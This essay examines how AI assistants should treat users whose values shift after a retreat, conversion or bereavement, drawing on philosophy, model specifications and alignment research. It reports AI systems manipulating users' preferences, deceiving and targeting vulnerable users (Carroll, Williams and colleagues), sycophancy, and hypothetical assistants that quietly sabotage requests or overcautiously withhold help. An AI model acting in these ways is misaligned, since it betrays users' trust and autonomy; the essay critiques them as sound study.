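Pettigrew suggests that how much weight another self deserves could depend on whether you have benefited from its sacrifices, how closely your memories and beliefs connect you to it, and how far you share its values. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew writes that duties to your other selves limit the weights but leave "a lot of wiggle room".

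The first consideration gives past Ana a claim over the $40,000 if she went without holidays to save it. The third reduces her weight, because she shares few of present Ana's values, at least about money and work. It also reduces the weight of a future Ana who has gone back to her old outlook. The more completely an experience changes someone, the less her earlier self counts. So in the cases that matter here, Pettigrew's method gives an answer closer to the person's current preferences than it first appears to.

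This may be acceptable when a person is deciding for herself, since someone has to set the weights. It is harder to accept when an assistant does the calculation. If the present Ana chooses the weights, she can choose ones that give the result she wants. If the assistant or the company behind it chooses them, it is deciding how much Ana's past should count in her own life, and a figure like 0.38 would make that decision look more scientific than it is. Ana could have set the weights before the retreat, but they would then be a kind of advance directive, with the same difficulties.

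The scales are just as uncertain. The scores in the table are comparable only if an 8 from the past Ana means as much as an 8 from the present Ana. Suppose the past Ana used the whole scale for questions about work and money, so that her 2 and 8 amount to 3.5 and 6.5 on the scale she uses today. With the weights that favoured her past self, resigning would then score 5.59 and staying 5.17, so the answer would change even though nobody's opinion had.

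Researchers can build a scale for one self by finding the best and worst outcomes she can imagine and asking what gamble between them she would consider just as good as, say, keeping her job. Linking two selves' scales is harder, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to possible solutions, including fixed points like those of a temperature scale. Ana may have some fixed points, since she probably feels the same about toothache and a good night's sleep as she did last year, and she could say how each plan compares with a month of either. But her past self can't answer new questions, so the assistant would have to guess her past self's answers from old messages about her pension.

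An assistant shouldn't rely on such a calculation to decide anything for Ana, but a rough version could help her if she did it herself. She might find that her plan comes out ahead only if she gives almost no weight to the person she was last year, and she may want to think about why.

### How AI researchers use the idea

AI researchers usually aim to make a system act on people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that a system can sometimes do better by acting on *informed* preferences. If learning a fact or thinking harder would change what a user wants, the system can aim at what she would want then. But this doesn't help when two sets of preferences are equally informed and differ because the person herself has changed. In that case, the researchers say, the later preferences are in no sense more rational than the earlier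 ones.

Several ways of handling changes in a user's preferences have problems. A system that always serves current preferences might manipulate them. Separating legitimate changes from illegitimate ones would help, but it isn't obvious how to do it. A weighted sum over a person's past, present and future preferences requires some way to choose the weights, and it treats her as a series of moments rather than as one person with one life to run.

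Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose instead that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, just as we expect a solicitor to meet the standards of that job. It should not assume it knows what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it should help her make an informed choice and stay neutral about which is best. It should respect her values, which can take priority over what she asks for in the moment, and let them develop without manipulating or restricting them. It should also respect other people.

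This is an improvement, because much good assistance doesn't depend on which self is the right one. A human assistant whose employer came back from a retreat with Ana's plans would probably draft the letter, mention the rent, and ask whether she was sure about the transfer, and he could do all this without a theory of personal change.

The proposal is less helpful when its standards depend on the disputed question. An assistant that puts Ana's values ahead of her immediate request still has to know which values are hers. It will resist the gift if it relies on last year's messages, but help if it relies on what she says today. The assistant should also allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't give a test for this and think that society should settle such standards collectively. That may be right, but until it happens, Ana's assistant has no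 answer.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a more definite test. It treats a user's preferences as a state that changes over time, partly because of what the AI system does. On this account, the system should try to improve the user's well-being within certain limits, one of which is reflective endorsement. This limit concerns how dissatisfied the user would be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at some final time, T. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer some revision that had been readily available. A way of acting is acceptable only if her dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance.

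This definition lets the later self decide. That has some appeal, since she knows how things turned out and has to live with them. But as with Paul's lobotomy patients, the change itself may have produced her approval. The verdict also depends on when T is, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Ana might approve of her resignation after six months, regret it after three years when her savings run out, and approve of it again after ten. Kanwal and Tran mention alternatives, such as requiring approval over a longer period.

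A deeper difficulty arises when the choice itself determines what the person will later prefer. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. She will regret either choice, so both fail the test unless the regret is mild enough to tolerate. Ana may have the opposite problem. If she resigns, her new life may strengthen her new values, and if she stays, they may fade, so she could easily be glad either way. Both choices would then pass, and the assistant still wouldn't know which one to help with.

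In addition to endorsement, Kanwal and Tran limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, forbid it to make their factual beliefs less accurate, and discourage conflict between their short-term wants and deeper commitments. These rules would stop an assistant from earning Ana's approval by talking her into liking whatever it had done. But the limit on influence compares what the system does with some baseline, such as doing very little, and Ana's values had already changed before she asked for help. An assistant could stay well within that limit and still carry out every wish she brought home from the retreat.

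Kanwal and Tran say their limits are one possible set and leave most of the details open, including how to measure dissatisfaction and how much of it to allow. Their most useful suggestion for Ana is that a system should give priority to keeping someone's options open when it can't tell what she wants or her preferences are unstable. Ana's preferences may still be changing, which is a much stronger reason to hesitate over a $40,000 transfer that she can't undo than over a resignation letter, which she can leave in her drafts.

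## Deciding on a particular request: waiting, reversibility and what to say

When Ana asks how much notice her contract requires, her earlier self, her present self and any better-informed version of her would all want the correct answer. Most requests after a transformative experience are like this. The versions of a user disagree when the assistant's help would lead to something one of them would regret, and the disagreement is most serious when the result is irreversible.

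### Sorting the requests

| Kind of help | Example | What Ana loses if her new values fade | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | How much notice must she give? | Nothing | Answer |
| Conversation | What did the retreat mean? | Usually little | Listen, ask questions, don't praise every plan |
| Drafting | A resignation letter | Nothing until she sends it | Draft it, and mention the rent |
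| Action | Transferring $40,000 | $40,000 | Confirm first, and suggest waiting |

Risk generally rises from the top of the table to the bottom, but there are exceptions. Months of flattering conversation could do Ana more harm than a small purchase, and drafting an angry message to her sister is almost the same as sending it if she will send it within a minute.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a request much like Ana's. A user who is tired of missing out on promotions wants a resignation letter and plans to quit tomorrow. The assistant remembers that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant mentions these goals and suggests other options before drafting anything. OpenAI counts simply supplying the letter as a violation.

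Mentioning the goals is right, but holding back the letter achieves little, because an unsent letter changes nothing. The assistant could put the reminder and the draft in the same reply. The example also assumes that the remembered goal is still the user's, which is in doubt after a retreat. Ana's assistant should therefore ask whether her savings target still matters to her rather than tell her it is her priority.

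For drafts and actions, six further questions help to show how careful the assistant should be:

| | Ana's gift | Ana's resignation | Daniel's baptism | Ruth's house sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Probably not | Only if her employer agrees | He can leave the church later | She can buy another house, at a cost |
| What does delay cost? | Little, unless the centre really is about to close | More weeks in a job she dislikes | Possibly a great deal, by his own beliefs | Upkeep, and living in rooms she can't bear |
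| How long since the experience? | Five days | Five days | Eight months | Three months |
| Who else gains? | The centre | Nobody obvious | Nobody financially | Perhaps a relative who wants to buy |
| Who else does it affect? | Anyone who relies on her savings | Her colleagues | His family | Children or grandchildren nearby |
| Is there an earlier instruction? | No | No | Yes, to argue with him | Only about the retirement plan |

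Ana made both requests in the same week, and both came from the same change of outlook, but they call for different treatment. The gift does worse on almost every row of the table.

OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree beforehand on which actions the assistant may take, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. If Ana set a limit of $500 when she first connected her bank account, the assistant would check with her before transferring $40,000, whatever had prompted the request. This is better than a special check on people who have been to retreats, because it doesn't treat her new values as suspect. But the limit shouldn't be so low that she has to approve every grocery order. OpenAI warns that people who must keep confirming trivial actions get used to approving everything.

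### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose Ana's new values will persist with probability p. If she acts now and they fade, she loses L. Waiting costs her c. By acting now, she can expect to lose (1 − p) × L. If she waits, and the wait reveals whether her values last, she loses only c, because she can then make the gift or keep the money as she prefers. So waiting is better when:

(1 − p) × L > c

For the gift, take p = 0.6, L = 40 and c = 1, with the costs in thousands of dollars. The left side is 0.4 × 40 = 16, which is far more than 1. The 0.6 is invented, but Ana would have to be more than 97.5% likely to keep her new values for acting at once to be the better choice.

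A wait may not expose a fading value. If it does so with probability q, the left side becomes q × (1 − p) × L. Ana's wait would still be worthwhile with only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the problem, since 0.1 × 16 is 1.6.

Waiting can also weaken a value that would otherwise have lasted. Clinicians call the work of making sense of a psychedelic session and applying it to ordinary life "integration". *Psychedelic integration*, a review of that work, found wide agreement that lessons tend to fade without active effort. If Ana spends two months at her old desk and loses interest in the centre, the delay may have caused the fading it was meant to detect. Suppose a value that would have lasted has a 20% chance of fading this way, and losing it is as bad as losing the $40,000. That adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 40, or 4.8, to the expected loss from waiting. The total of 5.8 is still well below 16, but the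 risk of fading is a good reason for Ana to use the time. She could volunteer at the centre for a weekend or give $500 now.

The calculation can easily favour acting now instead. Another guest might come home from the same retreat wanting to reconcile with his dying father, whom he hasn't spoken to for nine years. If the feeling fades, he will have made an awkward phone call, so L is perhaps 5. If he waits a month, there is an 80% chance that his father will die first, and if the feeling lasts he would rate that loss at 100. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5, or 2. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.8 × 100, or 48, so his assistant should help him find the hospital's number today.

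### Whose loss is L?

Putting a number on L still requires choosing between a person's earlier and later values. The 40 is how much an Ana who had gone back to her old outlook would lose by the gift. The present Ana might say instead, "If I go back to worrying about money, I'd rather the money were already gone." Like Parfit's young Russian, she would be giving early because she distrusts the person she may become. On her present values, the real loss would be her generosity, and a quick gift would limit the damage, so she can put L at zero or even below without making a mistake in the arithmetic.

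Estimating c, the harm of waiting, raises the same problem. An atheist would see postponing Daniel's baptism by three months as a small inconvenience. If Daniel believes that baptism matters for his salvation, the harm could be enormous for him. An assistant that set c at 1 in his case would be implicitly assuming that his religion is false.

The calculation is still useful for Ana's gift because the two sides differ so much. Waiting remains better as long as the loss to a future Ana who has changed her mind counts for more than a sixteenth of its full size. Part of that loss doesn't depend on her outlook, since she will have to pay rent either way. But the formula can't decide the matter when the figures are close, or when almost all of the cost depends on the disputed values.

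It also leaves open who may impose the wait, since waiting could be wise for Ana even if her assistant has no right to make her wait.

### What therapists and bereavement advisers recommend

People who work with psychedelics commonly advise against making big decisions straight after a session. The Institute of Noetic Sciences' *Art of Integration* compares quitting a job or leaving a spouse then to "drunk texting", and recommends taking time even over changes the person was already considering. The exception is immediate danger, which would apply to someone leaving a violent partner.

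This advice rests mostly on clinical experience and stories of regret. No good study seems to have compared people who waited with similar people who didn't. Some evidence also counts against assuming that changes at work are usually mistakes. In *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, 31.7% of the people still responding after two to three months reported improvements in their careers or working lives, and only 1–2% rated the experience negatively overall. An improvement might just mean getting on better with a manager, and unhappy people may have stopped responding. Still, *Psychedelic Harm Reduction and Integration*, a model for clinicians, lists a change of career path or living arrangements among the things that can help a patient build on a session.

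*Aspirational autonomy and psychedelic-assisted therapy in advanced cancer* (Davis, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a simple rule about waiting would have been dangerous. A 60-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer joined a psilocybin trial hoping for a mystical experience before she entered hospice care. The session was painful and left her bitterly disappointed, but during it she saw her soul in a narrow space, looking out towards a clearing, and realised that she didn't feel ready to die. She decided against hospice and planned to continue treatment.

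Some programmes tell patients to avoid major life changes for several weeks after a dose. Davis and colleagues think this is sensible general advice but should not be a fixed rule, because delaying cancer treatment can itself do harm. Nobody should make such a decision while still on the drug. After that, they argue, the decision should depend on whether the patient has the capacity to make this particular choice. They wanted her to discuss the benefits and burdens of treatment more than once, and someone to check that her preference persisted and fitted her wider values.

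They also point out that a patient can learn from a session that she isn't ready to die, but not that a particular treatment is right for her. Ana may likewise have learned from her retreat that she cares about the centre, but she can't have learned from it that $40,000 is the right amount or that the centre will spend it well.

Their article uses three patients as illustrations, but other guidance supports a similar balance. Greń, Tylš and colleagues (2023), in *Back from the rabbit hole*, warn therapists about "spiritual bypassing", where someone neglects relationships and everyday responsibilities because of a declared interest in spiritual matters. So it is fair to ask about Ana's rent. Matvey and Kelley (2022), in *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy*, worry about beliefs that "overshoot" and change how people behave, but also warn clinicians against infantilising patients. They recommend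 discussing possible changes in belief before treatment, so that patients can decide then whether they would accept them. The best time for an assistant to suggest a waiting rule is likewise before the retreat.

Official advice on bereavement is less rigid than the popular rule about waiting a year. *Mourning The Death Of A Spouse* (2022), from the US National Institutes of Health, recommends delaying decisions such as selling a home or leaving a job "until you are feeling better", if possible. *Managing Money Through Grief*, from FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, suggests dealing first with urgent matters, such as how much the family can afford to spend on the funeral.

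The words "if possible" matter, because some widows can't afford to wait. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, widows' individual incomes fall by an average of 11% a year. A woman who could barely cover the cost of her house before the death may lose money every month she waits.

### Cooling-off periods and motivational interviewing

Consumer law often gives people time to change their minds. In the United States, a federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes. People in Britain who buy something online usually have 14 days to cancel. Buyers don't have to give a reason, and nobody has to decide whether they were thinking clearly when they made the purchase.

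These rights to cancel may do less than lawmakers hoped. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses about them and found that few customers cancelled. Most buyers may have been content, but some probably forgot, didn't know their rights or disliked admitting a mistake.

The evidence is better for delays that come before an action. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared American states as their laws changed and estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%. A compulsory delay is justified there because it protects other people from being killed, and that reason doesn't apply to Ana's gift. But the result suggests that some strong impulses pass within days, and that a short delay can matter when the act is irreversible.

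An assistant can offer Ana something similar by scheduling the transfer for two months' time and letting her cancel it with one tap. Or it could ask her again in two months and send the money only if she says yes. If she forgets, the centre gets the money under the first arrangement and she keeps it under the second, so she should choose between them herself.

Motivational interviewing offers a model for the conversation. The psychologist William Miller developed it for problem drinkers and later worked on it with Stephen Rollnick. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client says, draws out the client's own reasons for changing, and asks permission before offering information. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 119 studies, Lundahl and colleagues found a small average benefit over weak alternatives such as a leaflet or a waiting list (effect size 0.28). Compared with other specific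 treatments, the effect size was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

The manner of motivational interviewing suits an assistant better than its purpose, which is usually to bring about a particular change, such as less drinking. Whether Ana should keep her job is an open question. If the assistant drew out only her reasons for staying, it would be steering her while appearing to listen. Asking for reasons on both sides is fairer, and Miller and Rose recommended this in a 2015 article for cases where the counsellor should remain neutral. But they also concluded that the exercise tends to weaken undecided people's commitment to change. Even a balanced list could therefore make Ana more likely to stay, so the assistant should offer the exercise without making it a condition of help.

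### A reply to Ana

Ana's current preferences favour both requests and her prior preferences favour neither, while reflection might lead her to a smaller gift and unpaid leave, or to the same plan in two months' time. But all three answers allow an unsent draft and support checking what the centre has told her. The assistant could reply:

"Here's a draft of your resignation letter, which I haven't sent. In March you wanted six months' expenses saved before you risked your job. Giving away $40,000 would leave you with two months' expenses. Does having six still matter to you? I suggest waiting two months before you send the money, because you probably can't get it back, but it's your decision."

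If Ana answers that she has thought about the money and wants to go ahead, the assistant should make the transfer, even though it may be an expensive mistake. Refusing would keep a competent adult from using her own savings because the assistant prefers the values she had last month.

Some of her replies should change this. If she mentions that someone from the centre is sitting beside her, the assistant should suggest that she first talk to someone unconnected with it. If she hasn't slept for several nights, the problem may be mania. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. In the approved reply, the assistant encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trust, instead of searching for flights. The lack of sleep is much better evidence of mania than the talk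 of universal truths, because many healthy people talk that way after a retreat.

The assistant should also be careful about helping Ana explain her whole life in light of one week. In *Participant experiences and recommendations for psychedelic clinical trials and future treatment delivery*, trial participants stressed the value of letting meaning develop gradually and not settling on a story too early. If she wants to write about the retreat, the assistant can help her describe what happened and leave the conclusions for later.

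### A reply to Daniel

Daniel now wants help with the baptism, his old instruction calls for an argument, and reflection can't decide between his two outlooks. But the assistant can respect both requests:

"I'd be glad to help you prepare, and we could start with the order of service. You once told me to argue against converting if you ever considered it. Would you like to hear that case, or should I delete the instruction?"

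If he wants the argument, the assistant should make it well, since a weak version would favor his present side without telling him. If he tells the assistant to delete the instruction, it should do so without arguing further. After eight months, the assistant has little reason to suggest waiting, and he can judge better than it can what he would lose by waiting.

### A reply to Ruth

If the assistant did what Ruth wants now, it would list the house and drop the plan. If it held her to the plan, it would be following an instruction made for two people, although she lives alone. What she would want on reflection depends largely on figures nobody has worked out yet.

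Suppose there is a 70% chance that she will still want to sell in four months. If she sells now and regrets it, moving back to a similar house will cost her $30,000 in fees and higher prices, so the expected cost of selling now is 30% of that, or $9,000. If the house costs her $1,500 a month more than living elsewhere, waiting four months costs $6,000, and she should probably wait. If it costs her $2,500 a month more, waiting costs $10,000, and she should probably sell. Her misery in the house is also a reason not to wait, and it could easily matter more than the money.

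Unlike Ana's, this decision is close, so the assistant would help most by getting better figures:

"I'm so sorry. We can go as slowly or as quickly as you need. I can arrange some valuations and compare the costs of staying and moving, without committing you to anything. Your retirement plan was made for two people, so would you like to work out a new one together?"

Ruth may not welcome the new figures. In the Center for Retirement Research's *Widows*, the financial adviser Kathleen Rehl recalls a client who felt she couldn't work any more but couldn't afford to retire early. Rehl talked with her gently about why the income mattered. Ruth's assistant should be equally frank if dropping the plan would leave her short of money at 80. Her need for the money would be the reason, and the promise she made before her husband died wouldn't strengthen it.

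### Three ways to get it wrong

| | Cheering on | Treating the change as illness | Silently holding to the old plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | "You've finally woken up! I'm sending the money now." | "This is probably the drug talking. Please see a psychiatrist." | It writes a deliberately weak letter. |
| Daniel | "Your old self was so lost. Welcome home!" | "Sudden religious interest can be a symptom." | It keeps finding reasons to suggest a later date. |
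| Ruth | "A fresh start is exactly what you deserve!" | "You may have a grief disorder." | It leaves the best valuation out of the comparison. |

Ana learns nothing about her choice from an assistant that cheers her on. The cheerful reply to Daniel also insults the man he used to be, and Daniel may not look down on that man.

Replies that treat the change as illness are wrong on the facts. Ruth can't meet the definition of prolonged grief disorder after three months, and eight months of churchgoing is hardly sudden. Such replies can also be a way for an assistant or its maker to avoid blame. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, warns that a model following a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about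 covering itself than about the person's needs.

The silent replies are the worst of the three, because Ana can't object to resistance she doesn't know about. By default, OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing hidden goals that affect what they write or do for a user. If Ruth's assistant thinks she should keep the house, it should tell her so and give her all the valuations.

### Is this paternalism?

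Someone could object that even the recommended replies are paternalistic. Ana asked the assistant for a letter and a transfer, not its opinion, yet it searched her old messages for a reason to hesitate. Millions of people use these systems, so a small nudge towards people's earlier plans could make it slightly harder for many of them to change their lives.

The objection is most persuasive when the old life was bad. Suppose a woman leaving a controlling husband asks her assistant for help finding a flat, and it reminds her that she once believed marriage was for life. Even if it mentions this only once and then finds the flat, the reminder could do real damage, because it repeats what her husband has been telling her.

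One reply is that saying nothing can also influence a user's decision. If the assistant knows that the gift will leave Ana with two months' expenses and doesn't mention it, she may decide without a fact she would have wanted. This is a good reason to give her the figure, but not to remind the woman leaving her husband of her old opinion of marriage, which she presumably remembers.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) suggests how far an assistant may go in holding a user back. Mill thought that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the harm is possible rather than certain, and the man is able to think about it, Mill held that others should warn him and then let him cross. An assistant that checks whether Ana knows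 about her savings is giving a warning. Once she has understood the figure, Mill's argument gives the assistant no reason to keep delaying. A longer delay would need another basis, such as a rule she made herself or real signs that she can't make the decision.

The companies' published guidance is close to this. OpenAI wants an assistant to briefly note when a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to voice concerns while respecting people's right to make decisions within their own lives. They add that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which matters when waiting looks like the cautious choice.

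An assistant can mention an earlier wish once without obstructing the user. Ana can dismiss the reminder in a few words and still get her letter. The assistant obstructs her if it makes her argue for its help, repeats the concern at every step, or works slowly to make her give up. It should raise the matter again only if something relevant has changed, for instance if the gift grows to $60,000.

Even if the assistant mentions something only once, it should be something the user can use. Ana can use her savings figure because she can check it against her rent. Daniel asked for his reminder. The assistant should not tell Ana that she used to find retreats silly, because that would only pass on her earlier self's disapproval.

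## How training and memory determine whose values are served

An assistant can give Ana, Daniel and Ruth the replies suggested above only if it was trained to do so and has the right facts in memory. Even if its makers never discussed whether it should serve a user's earlier or later values, it will favour one or the other, depending on when people rated the replies it learned from and which of the user's old statements the software keeps.

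### The timing of a rating

Suppose a company tests two replies on 100 people in Ana's position. In one, the assistant praises the plan and sends the $40,000 at once. In the other, it mentions how the gift would affect their savings and suggests waiting two months. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

| | Praise the plan and send the money | Mention the savings and suggest waiting |
|---|---|---|
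| Within a minute, all 100 people | 9 | 7 |
| A year later, the 60 whose new values lasted | 8 | 8 |
| A year later, the 40 whose new values faded | 1 | 8 |
| Average a year later | 5.2 | 8 |

Even if a company has no opinion about transformative experiences, training on immediate ratings will give it an assistant that praises the plan, while training on ratings collected a year later will give it one that mentions the savings.

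Collecting ratings a year later creates a different problem, because the assistant has time to change the people who will rate it. It could send the money and then spend months telling the 40 doubters that only shallow people regret being generous. If it persuaded them, everyone would rate it highly.

Users' immediate reactions influence AI products. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.3 Instant, a March 2026 model, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Using feedback this way is harmless if users only want shorter answers, but it may also encourage flattery. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

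Raters who have never met Ana have to guess what she would want, and the most obvious evidence is her latest message. So their ratings probably favour her current preferences too, unless they see her older messages and have instructions for using them.

### Alice's diet and Bob's conspiracies

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a system learns to satisfy preferences that it can also change. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

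In a second version of the story, the assistant's training has rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She approves of what the assistant did, although the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

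AI researchers usually represent what a person wants by a reward function, a rule that gives each thing the system does a score. The system learns to make the total as high as possible. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions:

total score = R<sub>θ</sub>(step 1) + R<sub>θ</sub>(step 2) + … + R<sub>θ</sub>(step H)

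If θ never changed, this would be the ordinary method. When θ can change, somebody has to choose which θ to use to judge each step, and the usual training methods fix that choice without anyone noticing. The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Ana's and Alice's requests are both ambiguous in this sense.

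In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. If the system counts each reaction as it happens, its running total is −100, then 0, then 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Daniel would face the same thing with an assistant that learned his values while he was an atheist and never updated them.

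Serving someone's original preferences can also lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores every further day at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still goes by his original preferences.

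### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, each of which sounds reasonable and fails somewhere.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the result | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
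| Initial | The person's at the start | It can lock her in, or make her miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only permitted behaviour |
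| Myopic | The person's now, counting only the next step | The system can still influence her, and it is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to have | There may be nothing useful that they all accept |

The table covers all three candidate answers for Ana. Serving her prior preferences matches the initial objective, and serving her current ones is closest to the real-time or myopic objective. Serving what she would endorse on reflection is a privileged objective, since someone must first decide which imagined version of her counts. Carroll and colleagues also classify two well-known proposals as privileged objectives, one that corrects people's cognitive biases and one that would follow what humanity would want if it knew more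 and thought faster.

The last objective is their own suggestion. The system may act only in ways that every version of the person would like at least as much as inaction. Among these, it chooses one to which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person welcomes, such as a tutor's.

The rule is very strict. Six months' unpaid leave did better than resigning or staying under Pettigrew's weighted average, but it fails this test. If doing nothing meant that Ana stayed in her job, the earlier Ana would object to the leave, because she rated staying at 8 and leave at 6. If doing nothing meant that Ana wrote her own letter and resigned, the present Ana would object, because she rated resigning at 9 and leave at 8. Checking the retreat centre's accounts and looking up her notice period would both pass, but for most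 of what she asked, the rule would limit her assistant to providing information.

Changing the story about Bob also changes what seems right, even if the numbers stay the same. Callard's student found classical music boring until she learned to love it. If the story involved classical music instead of conspiracy theories, the system's persistence would look like good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may be unable to identify the right objective from the mathematics alone.

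Their examples are tiny, with one or two states and a few invented scores. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real users. The analysis also assumes that the system knows exactly what the person wants in every state of mind. The researchers point out that this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge.

Carroll and colleagues say that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles both the final and the myopic objective. It resembles the final objective because the rater judges a reply after reading all of it, and the myopic one because usually nothing that happens later affects the score. The "final" self is therefore only about a minute older than the initial one. This makes ordinary training a poor guide to what Ana will think in spring, and it rewards whatever makes a reply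 look good at the end, including flattery.

### Looking further ahead

Limiting how far ahead the system plans can reduce its incentive to change Ana's preferences. A system that optimizes only its next reply gains nothing from a slow campaign to make her easier to please. A system that plans further ahead has more ways to influence her and more time to benefit. Suppose that changing someone's tastes loses the system 50 points once and then earns it an extra point a day. The change lowers its total score over a month but raises it over a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and one irreversible switch between them. If the person scores the system higher on average after the switch than she ever could without it, then planning far enough ahead always makes the switch worthwhile for the system.

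But a system that plans only one step ahead can miss later harm. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes readers' trust over time, and a system that doesn't account for that loss will keep serving it. YouTube experimented with planning further ahead partly for this reason. In Ana's case, a system trained on single replies would learn nothing from the month when her savings ran out.

### Asking people who know how it turned out

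Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to include the consequences of advice in its ratings without waiting for them to happen. They argued that someone who rates advice before acting on it is rating the outcome she expects, and that the advice can inflate her expectations. Their chatbots advised customers about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The researchers simulated what would happen to a customer who took the advice, such as discovering that a product lacked a feature she needed, and showed the evaluator this outcome before the rating.

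Chatbots trained with simulated hindsight served customers substantially better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in tests with people. The researchers' analysis suggests that hindsight helps even when the AI model itself generates the outcomes.

The method would work for the factual part of Ana's request. A rater who sees her bank balance three months after the gift can judge the two replies better, whatever the rater thinks of retreats. But the customers in those experiments wanted the same product before and after they bought it. To show a rater how Ana will feel in a year, the simulation would have to assume either that her new values last or that they fade, and that assumption would largely determine the rating.

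In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. People just back from a retreat are also a small share of users, so an assistant could treat them badly without visibly affecting its average score.

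No comparable experiment seems to have followed real users through a conversion or a bereavement, but a company could run one by asking volunteers to rate the same conversation within a day, at four weeks and at six months. Before the later ratings, it could show them what the assistant knew during the conversation and give them a few days to think, which would make the feedback reflective as well as delayed. Training could then favour replies that are rated reasonably well all three times, so that no single version of the user decides. In the invented ratings above, the reply that mentions the savings never falls below 7, while the other falls to 1.

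This would be slow and incomplete. Many volunteers would drop out, as they did in Nayak's psilocybin survey, and those who regret a gift may not want to discuss it. A rating after six months would also reflect much that the assistant didn't influence, such as whether Ana found another job. The model may also no longer be in use by then. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after releasing them, so a rating from six months later could only help train a successor.

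### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Companies can also write down how they want a model to behave and train it accordingly. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude (Askell et al., January 2026) directly in training. The constitution asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind them, and the standards she would expect it to meet without saying so. It also asks Claude to respect her decisions about her own life and give weight to her long-term flourishing.

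Ana's immediate desire is to transfer the $40,000. Her deeper goal might be to help people as she feels the centre helped her, and the transfer may or may not be a good way to do that. Her right to decide favours sending the money. Her long-term flourishing probably favours waiting, though she would dispute that if she now thinks flourishing has little to do with savings. Askell and colleagues want Claude to balance these considerations without being paternalistic, and warn it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. They don't say whether her old or new outlook should define flourishing.

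They suggest drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. For example, people generally see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. This rules out the worst replies to all three users. It is less help with Daniel's old instruction, because that wisdom includes conflicting views of conversion, such as the Church's and Voltaire's.

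Askell and colleagues use the idea of reflective endorsement more narrowly, to judge which forms of reliance on Claude are acceptable. These are the forms "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

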